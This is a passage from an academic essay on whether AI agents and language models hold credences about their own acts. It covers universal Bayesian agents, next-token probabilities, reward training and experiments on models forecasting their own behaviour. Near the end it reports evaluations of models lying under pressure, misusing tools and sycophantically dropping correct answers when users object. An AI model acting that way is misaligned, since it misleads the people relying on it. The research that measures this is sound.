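The joint model adds a reason to take the copy hypothesis seriously. A universe that contains the same program twice takes roughly half as long to describe as one that contains two different programs of the same length. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours universes containing similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any universal prior of this type links beliefs about the agent's policy with beliefs about its environment.

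A model that covers both players' acts automatically yields a probability for each player's act, including the agent's own. The agent doesn't need the probability of its own act to choose, but it does need the conditional credences that the same model supplies. This argument improves on Rabinowicz's reply that a harmless act credence need not be removed.

### Acts that the agent expects never to perform

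The act credence cancels only if it is above zero. If the agent were certain that it would not cooperate, every world in which it cooperates would have zero weight, and the value of cooperating would be 0/0. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every available action some probability. Otherwise, they say, the agent could not deliberate about taking it. Meulemans and colleagues call the same requirement a grain of uncertainty. An agent can easily meet it by including in its model one universe in which everything happens at random.

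The requirement resembles the weak thesis but has a different source. Levi thinks an act the agent has ruled out is no longer an option. Here the problem is that the agent can't divide by zero, which other designs avoid. AIXI's environment model takes the action as an input, so AIXI needs no credence in the action. Self-AIXI can predict the next percept in the same way, but if it took an act its self-model gave zero probability, it could not update the self-model to forecast what it would do next.

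A very small credence satisfies the requirement, but the agent's choice can then depend entirely on how it divides that credence between the other player's possible acts. Suppose the agent is almost certain that both players will defect, and gives one chance in a million to its own cooperation. Defecting is worth about 1. Cooperating is worth 2 if the twin also cooperates in every world that makes up that millionth, and 0 if the twin defects in all of them.

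Experience may never correct that division. An agent that always defects doesn't find out what would have happened if it had cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any environment, any combination of fixed, non-random policies can be the best response to beliefs that the agents' experience never contradicts. For example, an agent might believe that departing from its usual policy would show that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. Such an agent has no reason to experiment, however poor its usual policy is.

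### What an agent learns from its own act

The act credence also affects how much the agent learns about the twin by acting, and the agent learns more from an act it thought less likely. The agent in the second row of the table gives its own cooperation a probability of 0.05, but cooperates because that has the higher value. When it updates on this act, its credence that the twin will cooperate rises from 0.14 to 0.9. With the original beliefs, it would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.9.

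The agent's surprise is odd, because its own calculation has just shown that cooperating is better. Joyce and Hájek would both count that result as evidence about what the agent will do. But the formal self-model depends only on past acts and percepts, so the agent doesn't update on the calculation before it acts. This holds even if the model includes universes whose agents follow the same rule of choice and comes to give them more weight. Throughout deliberation, the agent has a credence about its act that leaves out some of the best evidence available to it.

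*Shaking the foundations* traced self-delusion to learning from one's own acts, so that practice also needs some defence. In *Universal AI as Imitation*, Ortega builds a universal agent that avoids it. This agent also considers programs that generate both actions and observations, but it treats its own actions as interventions. It chooses by sampling from its predictions of what it will do, so the probability it predicts for an act is also the act's chance.

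Meulemans and colleagues answer that an embedded agent's decision is an event in the universe, not an intervention from outside, so ignoring the act would discard evidence about any agent that works the same way. This argument is convincing for twins, whose acts have a common cause, but it doesn't justify self-delusion, where nothing connects the system's random pick with the payout. The evidential rule works well if the agent's hypotheses correctly describe how its acts come about. Language models may not meet this condition when they treat their own outputs as evidence.

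### When the agent's own policy is missing from its hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter's Joint AIXI shows what can go wrong if none of the hypotheses fits the agent. It applies a universal mixture to the whole sequence of acts and percepts, then plans as well as it can with the resulting predictions. Planning over the entire mixture is too hard for any program in the mixture, so Joint AIXI's own behaviour lies outside its hypotheses, and the usual guarantee that it will learn to predict does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

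They prove that joint AIXI can then fail in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the percept is the same digit. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the series of correct percepts falls to zero. AIXI would not have this problem. If it gave the copying environment an initial weight of one in a thousand, its probability for the series could never fall below one in a thousand, because that hypothesis would predict every percept correctly.

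Joint AIXI fails partly because its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Some programs in the mixture run forever without printing another digit, so their weight goes to neither of the possible next digits, 0 and 1. Suppose the mixture gives 0.60 to the correct digit, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.39 to no further output. Normalisation divides each digit's probability by the two digits' total, 0.61, which raises the correct digit's probability to about 0.98.

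With this repair, joint AIXI's predictions become accurate in every deterministic environment the theory covers, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open. They also note that joint AIXI may never take the troublesome actions when it chooses for itself, so their negative result doesn't show that the agent would behave badly in practice.

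Reflective oracles offer a more thorough solution. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, devised these imaginary devices to answer questions about how likely a program is to print a 1. The program may itself consult the oracle, which could create a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print a 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. An oracle that always answered "yes" would be wrong, and so would one that always answered "no". But the oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it gives each answer half the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answers are permitted.

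With a reflective oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include programs that reason the way the agent does. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses such an oracle to give Self-AIXI a set of policies that contains its own. Meulemans and colleagues do the same for embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter like this approach because a program can approximate one such oracle more and more closely, although the resulting agent would still need unlimited computing power.

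### Coming to know one's own policy

A convergence theorem applies to any embedded agent that gives the true universe some initial weight among its hypotheses. The agent's predictions of both its acts and its percepts almost surely approach the true probabilities, so its self-model comes to match the policy it actually follows. If that policy is deterministic, the agent's credence in the act it is about to choose approaches 1.

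Suppose an agent that always cooperates gives equal weight at first to the hypotheses that it always cooperates and that it decides each round by tossing a fair coin. Its credence that it will cooperate in the next round starts at 0.75, and rises to 0.985 after five rounds and 0.9995 after ten. It never reaches 1, because the agent always gives the coin-tossing hypothesis a little weight.

This is a problem for the weak thesis, even though the agent never violates it. The agent gives defection some probability in every round, but only because of a doubt that shrinks each round and has little to do with whether the agent is deliberating. The agent compares cooperating with defecting by the same calculation in the tenth round as in the first.

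In the limit, the agent's credence that it will defect is zero, and it can no longer calculate what defecting is worth. Meulemans and colleagues solve this by starting with beliefs that give defection a small probability ε and letting ε shrink to zero. If the twin defects whenever the agent does under these beliefs, defecting is worth 1 for every ε and cooperating is worth 2. The agent can keep these values at the limit, and it cooperates as it predicted. If the twin cooperates when the agent defects, defecting is worth 3, and an agent that was certain it would cooperate would choose to defect. Both sets of beliefs end in certainty that the two players will cooperate, so that certainty alone doesn't determine what the agent should do.

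Meulemans and colleagues also explain free will by the agent's uncertainty about its own policy. Even if the universe fixes what the agent will do, several acts are possible from the agent's point of view, because it doesn't know which universe it is in or which policy it is running. This account fits the weak thesis well, but it implies that an agent has fewer options the better it knows itself. Yet an agent that has cooperated ten times and is 99.95 per cent sure that it will do so again would defect at once if it learned that an unrelated player had replaced its twin. It can defect because of how it compares the two acts, not because it still has some doubt about which one it will choose.

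## Next-token probabilities in language models

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Keeling and Street (2024) describe the procedure in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. A neural network scores each token based on the text so far, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. A program then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text as the model's output and runs the network again. If the text asks who directed *Fight Club*, the first draw may be "David" and the next "Fincher".

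### Predicting a writer and producing text

Developers first train the network on a huge body of existing text, a stage called pretraining. The network reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to the token that came next. Its loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose that after a certain phrase, writers put "train" seven times in ten and "car" the other three. A network that gives "train" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76.

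Researchers use scoring rules with this property to elicit people's credences, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Someone paid according to such a rule maximizes her expected payment by reporting her exact credences. Training a network involves no payment, but it pushes the network's numbers towards the same target.

During pretraining, the probabilities are for words in text that other people wrote. Once a program samples from the network, 0.7 becomes the chance that the system itself will write "train", even if nothing inside the network has changed.

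Pretraining also affects calibration on whole answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled fifty answers to each of many questions and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They compared the largest group's share of the samples with how often its answer was right. For pretrained models that answered directly, the two figures nearly always agreed. When about 70 per cent of a model's samples gave the same answer, that answer was right about 70 per cent of the time.

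Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by considering a poorly calibrated model. Suppose the answers it gives with 70 per cent probability are right only 60 per cent of the time. It could reduce its loss by making those answers slightly less likely, and training should make such an easy improvement. But to make an answer less likely from the first token onwards, the model needs information about how likely it is to end up giving that answer. They therefore expect good calibration where a model can easily learn to predict its own answers, whether or not they are right. To test this, they added small trainable components to pretrained models and trained them to predict the models' answers to school mathematics problems. Where the predictions were good, the models were also well calibrated.

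These results suggest that much information about the coming answer is available to the network before it writes anything. They don't show that the network already makes the forecast, because the added component had to learn to make it.

A calibrated model that samples its answers resembles a Thompson sampler because it outputs "Paris" with probability 0.7 when its training supports that answer to degree 0.7.

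### What reward training changes

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with rewards. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that, in reinforcement learning terms, the tokens are now actions and the model's distribution over them is the policy. A second model, trained on human preferences, typically scores each finished response.

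If the score were all that mattered, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the scores were perfect. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

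π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where x is a whole response, π₀ is the pretrained model, r is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a pretrained travel assistant is equally likely to recommend the train and the car. The train earns a reward of 1, the car earns 0, and β is 1. The new probability of recommending the train is

0.5 × e¹ / (0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁰) = 1.36 / 1.86 = 0.73

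and the car gets 0.27. With equal starting probabilities, this is the softmax rule again, with rewards in place of estimated values. If the pretrained model had recommended the train with probability 0.1, the same rewards would have raised the figure only to 0.23. The trained number therefore mixes how often writers say something with how well it scores, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the number alone.

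Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the pretrained model supplies the prior and the reward supplies evidence about which responses are best. On this interpretation, 0.73 looks like a credence about what a good response would be. But the developers choose β, and halving it to 0.5 raises the figure to 0.88 without any new evidence about trains. This is a reason to doubt that the figure is a credence, and the softmax learner's temperature raised the same doubt.

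A small β can also remove much of the variety in a model's answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only distinguish right from wrong. Ideally, training would remove the wrong answers and keep the pretrained model's proportions among the right ones. Networks often can't represent that distribution, so training tends towards a shrinking set of right answers. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a stronger penalty preserves more variety but lowers training accuracy.

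Nakkiran and colleagues found that this kind of training can also destroy calibration. They compared three versions of the same model. The pretrained version and one trained further to predict good example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the version then trained on preferences was not. Models trained this way were typically overconfident. If such a model gives the same answer in 95 of 100 samples, an observer can still confidently predict its next answer, but no longer has the same reason to think that the answer is right.

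### Three readings of one number

Suppose the assistant's next-token distribution assigns probability 0.7 to "train" and 0.3 to "car". The 0.7 could be a credence about how the text continues, the chance that the assistant outputs "train", or the assistant's credence about its own act.

Pretraining favours reading the 0.7 as a credence about text. The number changes with evidence, so an earlier mention of a rail strike would lower it. Most of this evidence is about the writer and the subject, so when the assistant is the writer, some of it is about the assistant. If the transcript shows that the assistant has already recommended the train ten times, a pretrained model will probably raise the number, because writers tend to be consistent. The number therefore partly passes the first test for an act credence, which is that it tracks evidence about what the system will do. It fails the second,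 because the network doesn't use it to work out the value of recommending the train or the car. It also fails the third, which requires the system to hold the credence while still deciding. During pretraining there is no act to decide on, and in use the network produces the number only at the end of its calculation. It passes the fourth, because the network that computes the number also helps to produce the output.

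Read as the chance of an output, the number is correct only for one way of sampling. If the user sets the temperature to 0.5, the sampling program in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.84

The assistant now writes "train" with probability 0.84 and "car" with probability 0.16. If the user sets the program to always take the most probable token, the chance of "train" is 1. The network computes 0.7 in all three cases. The actual chance is a property of the network and the sampling program together, and it exists whether or not anything represents it. On this reading, the network's number fails the first test because it would stay at 0.7 if the sampler broke down. It fails the second for the same reason as before. The number exists while the draw is pending, but by then the network has nothing left to compare. On the fourth test, the network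 is only one part of the system that determines the output.

The figure of 0.7 would be a credence about the assistant's own act only if it were a forecast of the token that the system is about to produce. At a temperature of 1 the forecast is perfectly accurate, but 0.2 would have been just as accurate, because the sampler would have followed that figure instead. The motor in *FixDT* that turns on with whatever probability the robot assigns has the same feature. At a temperature of 0.5, a forecast over two tokens can be accurate only if it is 0, 0.5 or 1, because the sampler moves every other value further from 0.5. If engineers trained the network to predict its own samples at that temperature, its figure would rise from 0.7 to 0.84, then to 0.97, and on towards 1. Correcting the number to fit the act would therefore change the act, so this reading fits the first test poorly. It fails the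 second and third tests as before. Only the fourth test favours it, because the forecaster would be part of the system that acts.

### Mistaking an output for evidence

A model's treatment of its own earlier words gives a further reason to doubt that it represents them as its own acts. *Shaking the foundations*, which named the error of self-delusion, explains it with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who always knew which box held the prize. The model isn't told where the prize is, so it predicts that the expert would say "left" with probability 0.5. It then imitates the expert by sampling from this prediction and happens to draw "left". If it treats the word as something the expert said, Bayes' rule gives

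P(prize on the left | "left") = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would have done the same if it had drawn "right". If it instead treats its word as an intervention, it leaves out the factor for how likely the expert was to say "left", and the probability of finding the prize stays at 0.5 until it opens the box.

The error can persist despite bad results. In another example in *Shaking the foundations*, the expert plays the best of five slot machines with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best machine pays out three times in four and the others once in four. Suppose the imitator plays machine three and loses. It treats its own play as six-to-one evidence that machine three is the best rather than any other, and the loss as three-to-one evidence against. Its odds that machine three is the best therefore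 double. In one simulated run of twenty rounds, the imitator chose the same inferior machine nineteen times and won five times. In all three runs where it treated its plays as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

A similar problem arises in language models because writers know things their readers don't. *Shaking the foundations* describes a hypothetical fast-food assistant that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has told it that the menu is tacos. Only the customer's words are evidence about the menu, but a model trained just to continue text treats both speakers' words the same way. The paper proposes letting the model produce its own word during training, then scoring it on what an expert would have said at that point. This requires an expert who is available to answer, so the problem remains open when there are only finished records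 to learn from.

A purely pretrained model that makes this error doesn't represent "left" as its own guess, because guessing wouldn't make it more confident about the prize. Its earlier 0.5 was a credence about what an informed expert would say, which counts heavily against reading it as a credence about the model's own act.

The case is less clear for chat models. Their text contains markers that show who is speaking, and reward training gives them experience of what follows their own outputs, so they could learn to recognise their own guesses as guesses. The error also matters little when later text reveals the hidden facts. Meulemans and colleagues offer their embedded Bayesian agents as an idealised model of such systems, since both predict acts and percepts together. But they note that reward training usually uses the predictor only as a starting point for the policy.

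### Whether a language model has credences at all

All these readings leave open whether a language model can have credences about anything. Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute credences to language models mean it literally. They find it plausible that such credences exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual methods would measure them correctly.

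One difficulty is that the network gives probabilities to tokens, whereas credences concern propositions. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and its next-token distribution is as follows.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 |
| "Absolutely" | 0.1 |
| "No" | 0.1 |
| "Probably" | 0.2 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

Reading the credence from the probability of "Yes" alone gives 0.5. Adding the probability of "Absolutely" raises it to 0.6. Dividing this sum by the total probability of clear affirmations and denials gives 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. Keeling and Street object that this last method ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and they see no obvious way to include it. Rewording the question can also change the numbers.

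The difficulty is less serious for the model's own acts. To find the chance that the model will affirm that Fincher directed the film, one can add up the probabilities of all the responses that affirm it, as Nakkiran and colleagues did when they grouped answers by meaning. But the total is still only the chance that the model will act this way, not the model's credence that it will.

Keeling and Street also consider asking a model the same question many times and treating the share of responses that give an answer as the model's credence in that answer. They suggest sampling at a temperature of 1, with no tokens excluded, because other settings distort the shares. But they say nobody has explained why even these shares should reveal credences. Nakkiran and colleagues have since given a partial explanation for pretrained models, which is that training pushes an answer's share towards the rate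 at which that answer is right. Their explanation doesn't carry over to reward-trained models.

Some sceptics base their case on what training rewards. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because developers train these models end to end to predict tokens, any beliefs they have would be about statistical correlations between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein had already objected that a similar argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet we often track the truth as a means to it, and a network might do the same in order to predict text. Their reply is convincing, but it shows only that a network could have beliefs about the world.

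Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an internal state that works like a belief. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to be able to answer, coherent across related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used in determining the model's output. They report that some early attempts to find such states failed on coherence. Researchers had trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a network's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. Its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included negated sentences.

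The standard of use requires a belief to help produce the model's next-token probabilities, so those probabilities can't themselves be the belief. They are closer to an inclination to speak, which the model's beliefs may have shaped.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) offers the strongest recent evidence that language models have something like credences. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked sixteen questions, some about probabilities and some requiring a decision. They tried to explain all sixteen responses with one hidden number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, a number inferred from one type of question ranked the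 responses to the other type correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. A single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three equivalent ways, as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept the bet than to make the same decision under the other two descriptions. Their betting rates would therefore have been a poor guide to their degrees of belief, as Rabinowicz suspected might be true of agents in general. The difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

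These results make it reasonable to say that capable models have credences in a behavioural sense. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. Keeling and Street, who use "credence" for psychologically real states, could take that position.

The credences in the experiment are about patients, players and experiments, not about the model's own decisions. Suppose a model should order a test whenever a patient's risk of kidney disease is above one third, and its credence that the patient has the disease is 0.4. A capable model will then order the test most of the time, so the probability of its act may be close to 1, well above its credence of 0.4. Spohn thinks decisions work this way.

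### The probability of an unfinished answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks much more like deliberation than a single pass through a network does. While the reasoning is unfinished, "the probability of the answer" can mean two things. Suppose the travel assistant's reasoning is equally likely to turn next to price or to speed. If it turns to price, the assistant will end up recommending the train with probability 0.9, and if it turns to speed, with probability 0.3. The chance that it will eventually recommend the train is

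0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

But if someone stopped the assistant now and demanded an answer without more reasoning, it might say "train" with probability 0.2. The 0.6 is about where its reasoning will lead. The network's next-token distribution at that moment gives neither probability, because the next token is another word of the reasoning.

The network may contain no estimate of the 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that on hard problems a model usually can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. They found that pretrained models became poorly calibrated in mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100 per cent of the samples.

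Researchers can measure the other figure directly. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a method that cuts the reasoning off after each step, inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and samples an answer. This shows how the answer changes as the reasoning proceeds.

The results depend heavily on the task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that forecasts world events. When forced to answer before any reasoning, the model gave its usual final answer on 67 per cent of test questions, and reasoning mostly concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested a small model on 200 school mathematics problems and found that fewer than 4 per cent of the correct answers were available after the first step, with accuracy rising gradually as the reasoning went on. The forecasting result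 doesn't prove that the model had settled on an answer before reasoning, since two separate attempts at a question with few plausible answers will often agree. The mathematics result is harder to explain in other ways, and suggests that the reasoning produced the answer.

Probes can also track an answer as it forms, but they don't always agree with forced answers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared the two methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. When the methods disagreed early in a model's reasoning on a general knowledge test, the forced answer was right more often for DeepSeek-R1, while the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS. A model may therefore have no single leaning partway through its reasoning.

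Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a choice that is more clearly an act: whether the model calls an outside tool. A probe could predict the choice with high confidence from the network's internal activity, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then shifted that activity toward the opposite choice, which changed what the model did in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new choice.

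The internal state in this experiment both predicts the act and helps to cause it. If it were only a forecast, changing it would not normally change the act. Liu and Price's term "partial intention" therefore describes it better than "credence", at least where changing the state reliably changes the choice.

Reasoning does change a model's credences about things other than its own acts. Smolin and Wilder had models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the replies. A model can revise its view of a patient as it reasons, and decide whether to order a test based on that view, without ever estimating how likely it is to order one.

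This makes act credences difficult to defend. The model seems least able to forecast its answers on hard mathematics problems, where the answer depends most on the reasoning. Where an early state predicts the choice well, the model may already have done much of the deciding. The forecasting model is the best case for act credences, because its early leaning was informative and yet its final answer differed on a third of the questions. Hájek could say that the leaning counts as a forecast even though it is imperfect. But the researchers obtained it by stopping the model and making it answer, and their measurements don't show that the model uses any such forecast while it reasons.

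## How well language models predict their own choices

Researchers can also look for act credences by asking a language model what it will do and scoring its forecast against what it then does. Most of these experiments test whether models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information about their own behaviour that an observer with the same evidence would lack. Levi and Spohn were concerned with the credences an agent has while deciding, and a model could forecast its behaviour well without ever doing so in the middle of a decision.

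### Forecasting a short output

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024), an early test, used a large set of questions to measure what models know about themselves and their circumstances. One of its tasks, Predict Tokens, is similar to the forecasting tasks in later experiments.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to forecast their own outputs. Each question described a prompt and asked for a property of the output the model would give, such as the second character of the word it would use to complete a sentence. They asked for a property because, if asked for the output itself, a model could ignore the hypothetical wording and just respond to the prompt inside it. The model had to answer without written reasoning. Binder and colleagues then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its output with the forecast.

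Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. To find out whether a model was using anything beyond those examples, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| What the models forecast | Forecast by the model itself | Forecast by the second model |
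|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short outputs | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short outputs | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether a hint or follow-up would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

More examples did not close the gap on short outputs, as GPT-4o's accuracy in forecasting Llama's answers levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. But Llama had no advantage in forecasting whether it would give way to a question such as "Are you sure?". On long outputs, the models did not beat the rule of always guessing the most common answer, for example when forecasting the main character's name in a story they would write. The training improved performance on Predict Tokens, one of Laine and colleagues' tasks, but not consistently on the others.

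Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may begin to produce the output internally and then read the property off it. This self-simulation would explain both the models' calibration and their failure on long outputs, which are too much to produce in one pass through the network. Suppose a model prompted to name an animal outputs "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If it internally selects an animal in the same way and reports the second letter, it will output "a" 70 per cent of the time, which matches the true frequency. On a task like this, training cut the average gap between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, although the training examples had included only its most likely outputs. GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama were still off by 21.3 points after training.

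Another experiment changed GPT-4o's habits by training it on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, even though the training examples contained no forecasts. An act credence should also change when the agent's upcoming act changes. But if GPT-4o was simulating itself, its forecasts changed because the process that produces its outputs had changed.

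### Privileged access or similarity

GPT-4o and Llama may predict each other badly just because they are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models of varying similarity, including some that differed only in the random seed used in training. For each of 21 open models, they measured which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, then asked it which sentence was better English. In a second experiment, they did the same with pairs of words that could continue a text.

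If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should follow them more closely than they follow a near-copy's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers predicted another model's probabilities better the more similar the two models were, and being the same model gave no further improvement. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was at most 0.25.

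This is a good objection to Binder and colleagues' comparison, but it doesn't refute their result. Song and colleagues did not train their models to forecast themselves, and they asked which sentence was better, not which one the model would write. The decisive experiment would be to train a near-copy of Llama to forecast Llama. If the copy also reached 48.5 per cent, both models might be simulating themselves, since the copy's own answers would usually match Llama's. Llama would then have an accurate way of forecasting its outputs, but the copy could use it too.

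*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies a similar standard to sampling temperature, a setting outside the network. A model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own temperature was high or low. Another model saw the same prompt and sentence and made the same judgement. The first model's report would count as introspection only if it was more reliable than the second model's, and it was not.

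Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models how an edit to a prompt would affect their behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The researchers trained models to predict whether such edits would change their behaviour, and the models' predictions improved, even on prompts from a new source. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models used introspection to make these predictions. The improvement alone can't show whether they did, because another model trained on the same data might do equally well.

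There is also some evidence for privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a separate predictor forecast the model's other answers. The researchers replaced some explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every model family tested, including one that doesn't write out reasoning before it answers. However, the replacements always came from a different family, so explanations from another model in the same family might have helped just as much.

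### Forecasting the outcome of deliberation

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the philosophers' question, because it has models predict where their own reasoning will lead. The researchers generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, by combining moral conflicts (such as loyalty to a friend versus telling the truth), relationships, settings and complications. Three language models judged every dilemma, and the researchers kept the 196 on which these judges disagreed enough.

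Naphade and colleagues put each dilemma to a model in three ways. In the reasoned version, the model thought step by step and then stated its probabilities of taking option A and option B, which they averaged over ten runs. In the forecast version, they told the model that it was about to reason through the dilemma, instructed it "Do not solve it now", and asked what probabilities its future self would give. In the "gut" version, the model stated its probabilities straight away.

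The researchers then measured how far the forecast and the gut answer each were from the reasoned average, using the KL divergence. Suppose the reasoned average is 0.7 for option A, the forecast is 0.6 and the gut answer is 0.95. The divergences are

forecast: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.02

gut: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.32

so the forecast is much closer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the forecasts were on average much closer to the reasoned answers than the gut answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has some access to its eventual answer before it reasons, even when its immediate answer is different.

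That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. KL divergence heavily penalises confident wrong answers, so a model can do better just by being less confident. In the example above, an uninformed forecaster that always gave 0.5 would have a divergence of 0.08, a quarter of the gut answer's. A prompt that mentions careful reasoning and a future self may well make a model less confident. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the forecasts also rank the dilemmas correctly, giving higher probabilities for option A where the reasoned answers favour it more strongly.

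Naphade and colleagues' own analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests another explanation. They found that, at the point in the network where the forecast and the gut answer diverged, the forecast prompt spread attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma. Copying this attention pattern into the gut version reproduced 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two answers. They conjecture that this pattern leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the forecast comes closer to the reasoned answer because the prompt already produces a fuller analysis of what to do, not because the model uses information about itself.

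Comparing models could help to separate these explanations. Naphade and colleagues tested models on their own outputs and on one another's, and found that they generally did better on their own (p = 0.021). But this figure pools four tasks, and only one involves dilemmas. The others were predicting a particular word in the model's upcoming answer, recognising which prompt had produced a text, and guessing a word from clues the model had written. The result is moderate evidence that models have some advantage with their own outputs, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 knew more than another model would about how it would resolve a dilemma.

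The models also never chose an option. After reasoning, they stated a probability of taking each one, so the earlier forecast was of these stated probabilities. A final answer of 0.7 for A might express uncertainty about what the model would do, or only how strongly it favours A. Joyce allows both meanings for an act probability. An experiment on act credences should require the model to choose an option at the end.

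### What models say about themselves in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, make a strong case that when models describe themselves, they mostly describe AI assistants in general. They ran nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of lying under pressure, demographic bias and misuse of tools, on twelve models or model settings from six companies. Each evaluation covers many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for instance, each condition is a school or university subject, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when a user objects. The model forecasts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates.

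Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same and changed only whom the question was about. They also tested how well the forecasts other models made about themselves fitted the target model.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
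| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models did better when they saw the exact questions, but asking them about themselves brought no benefit, since their answers had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured record on other conditions, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour, while those of a separate model given the same record reached 0.28. Predicting each model's behaviour from the average of the other models' measured behaviour gave a correlation of 0.53.

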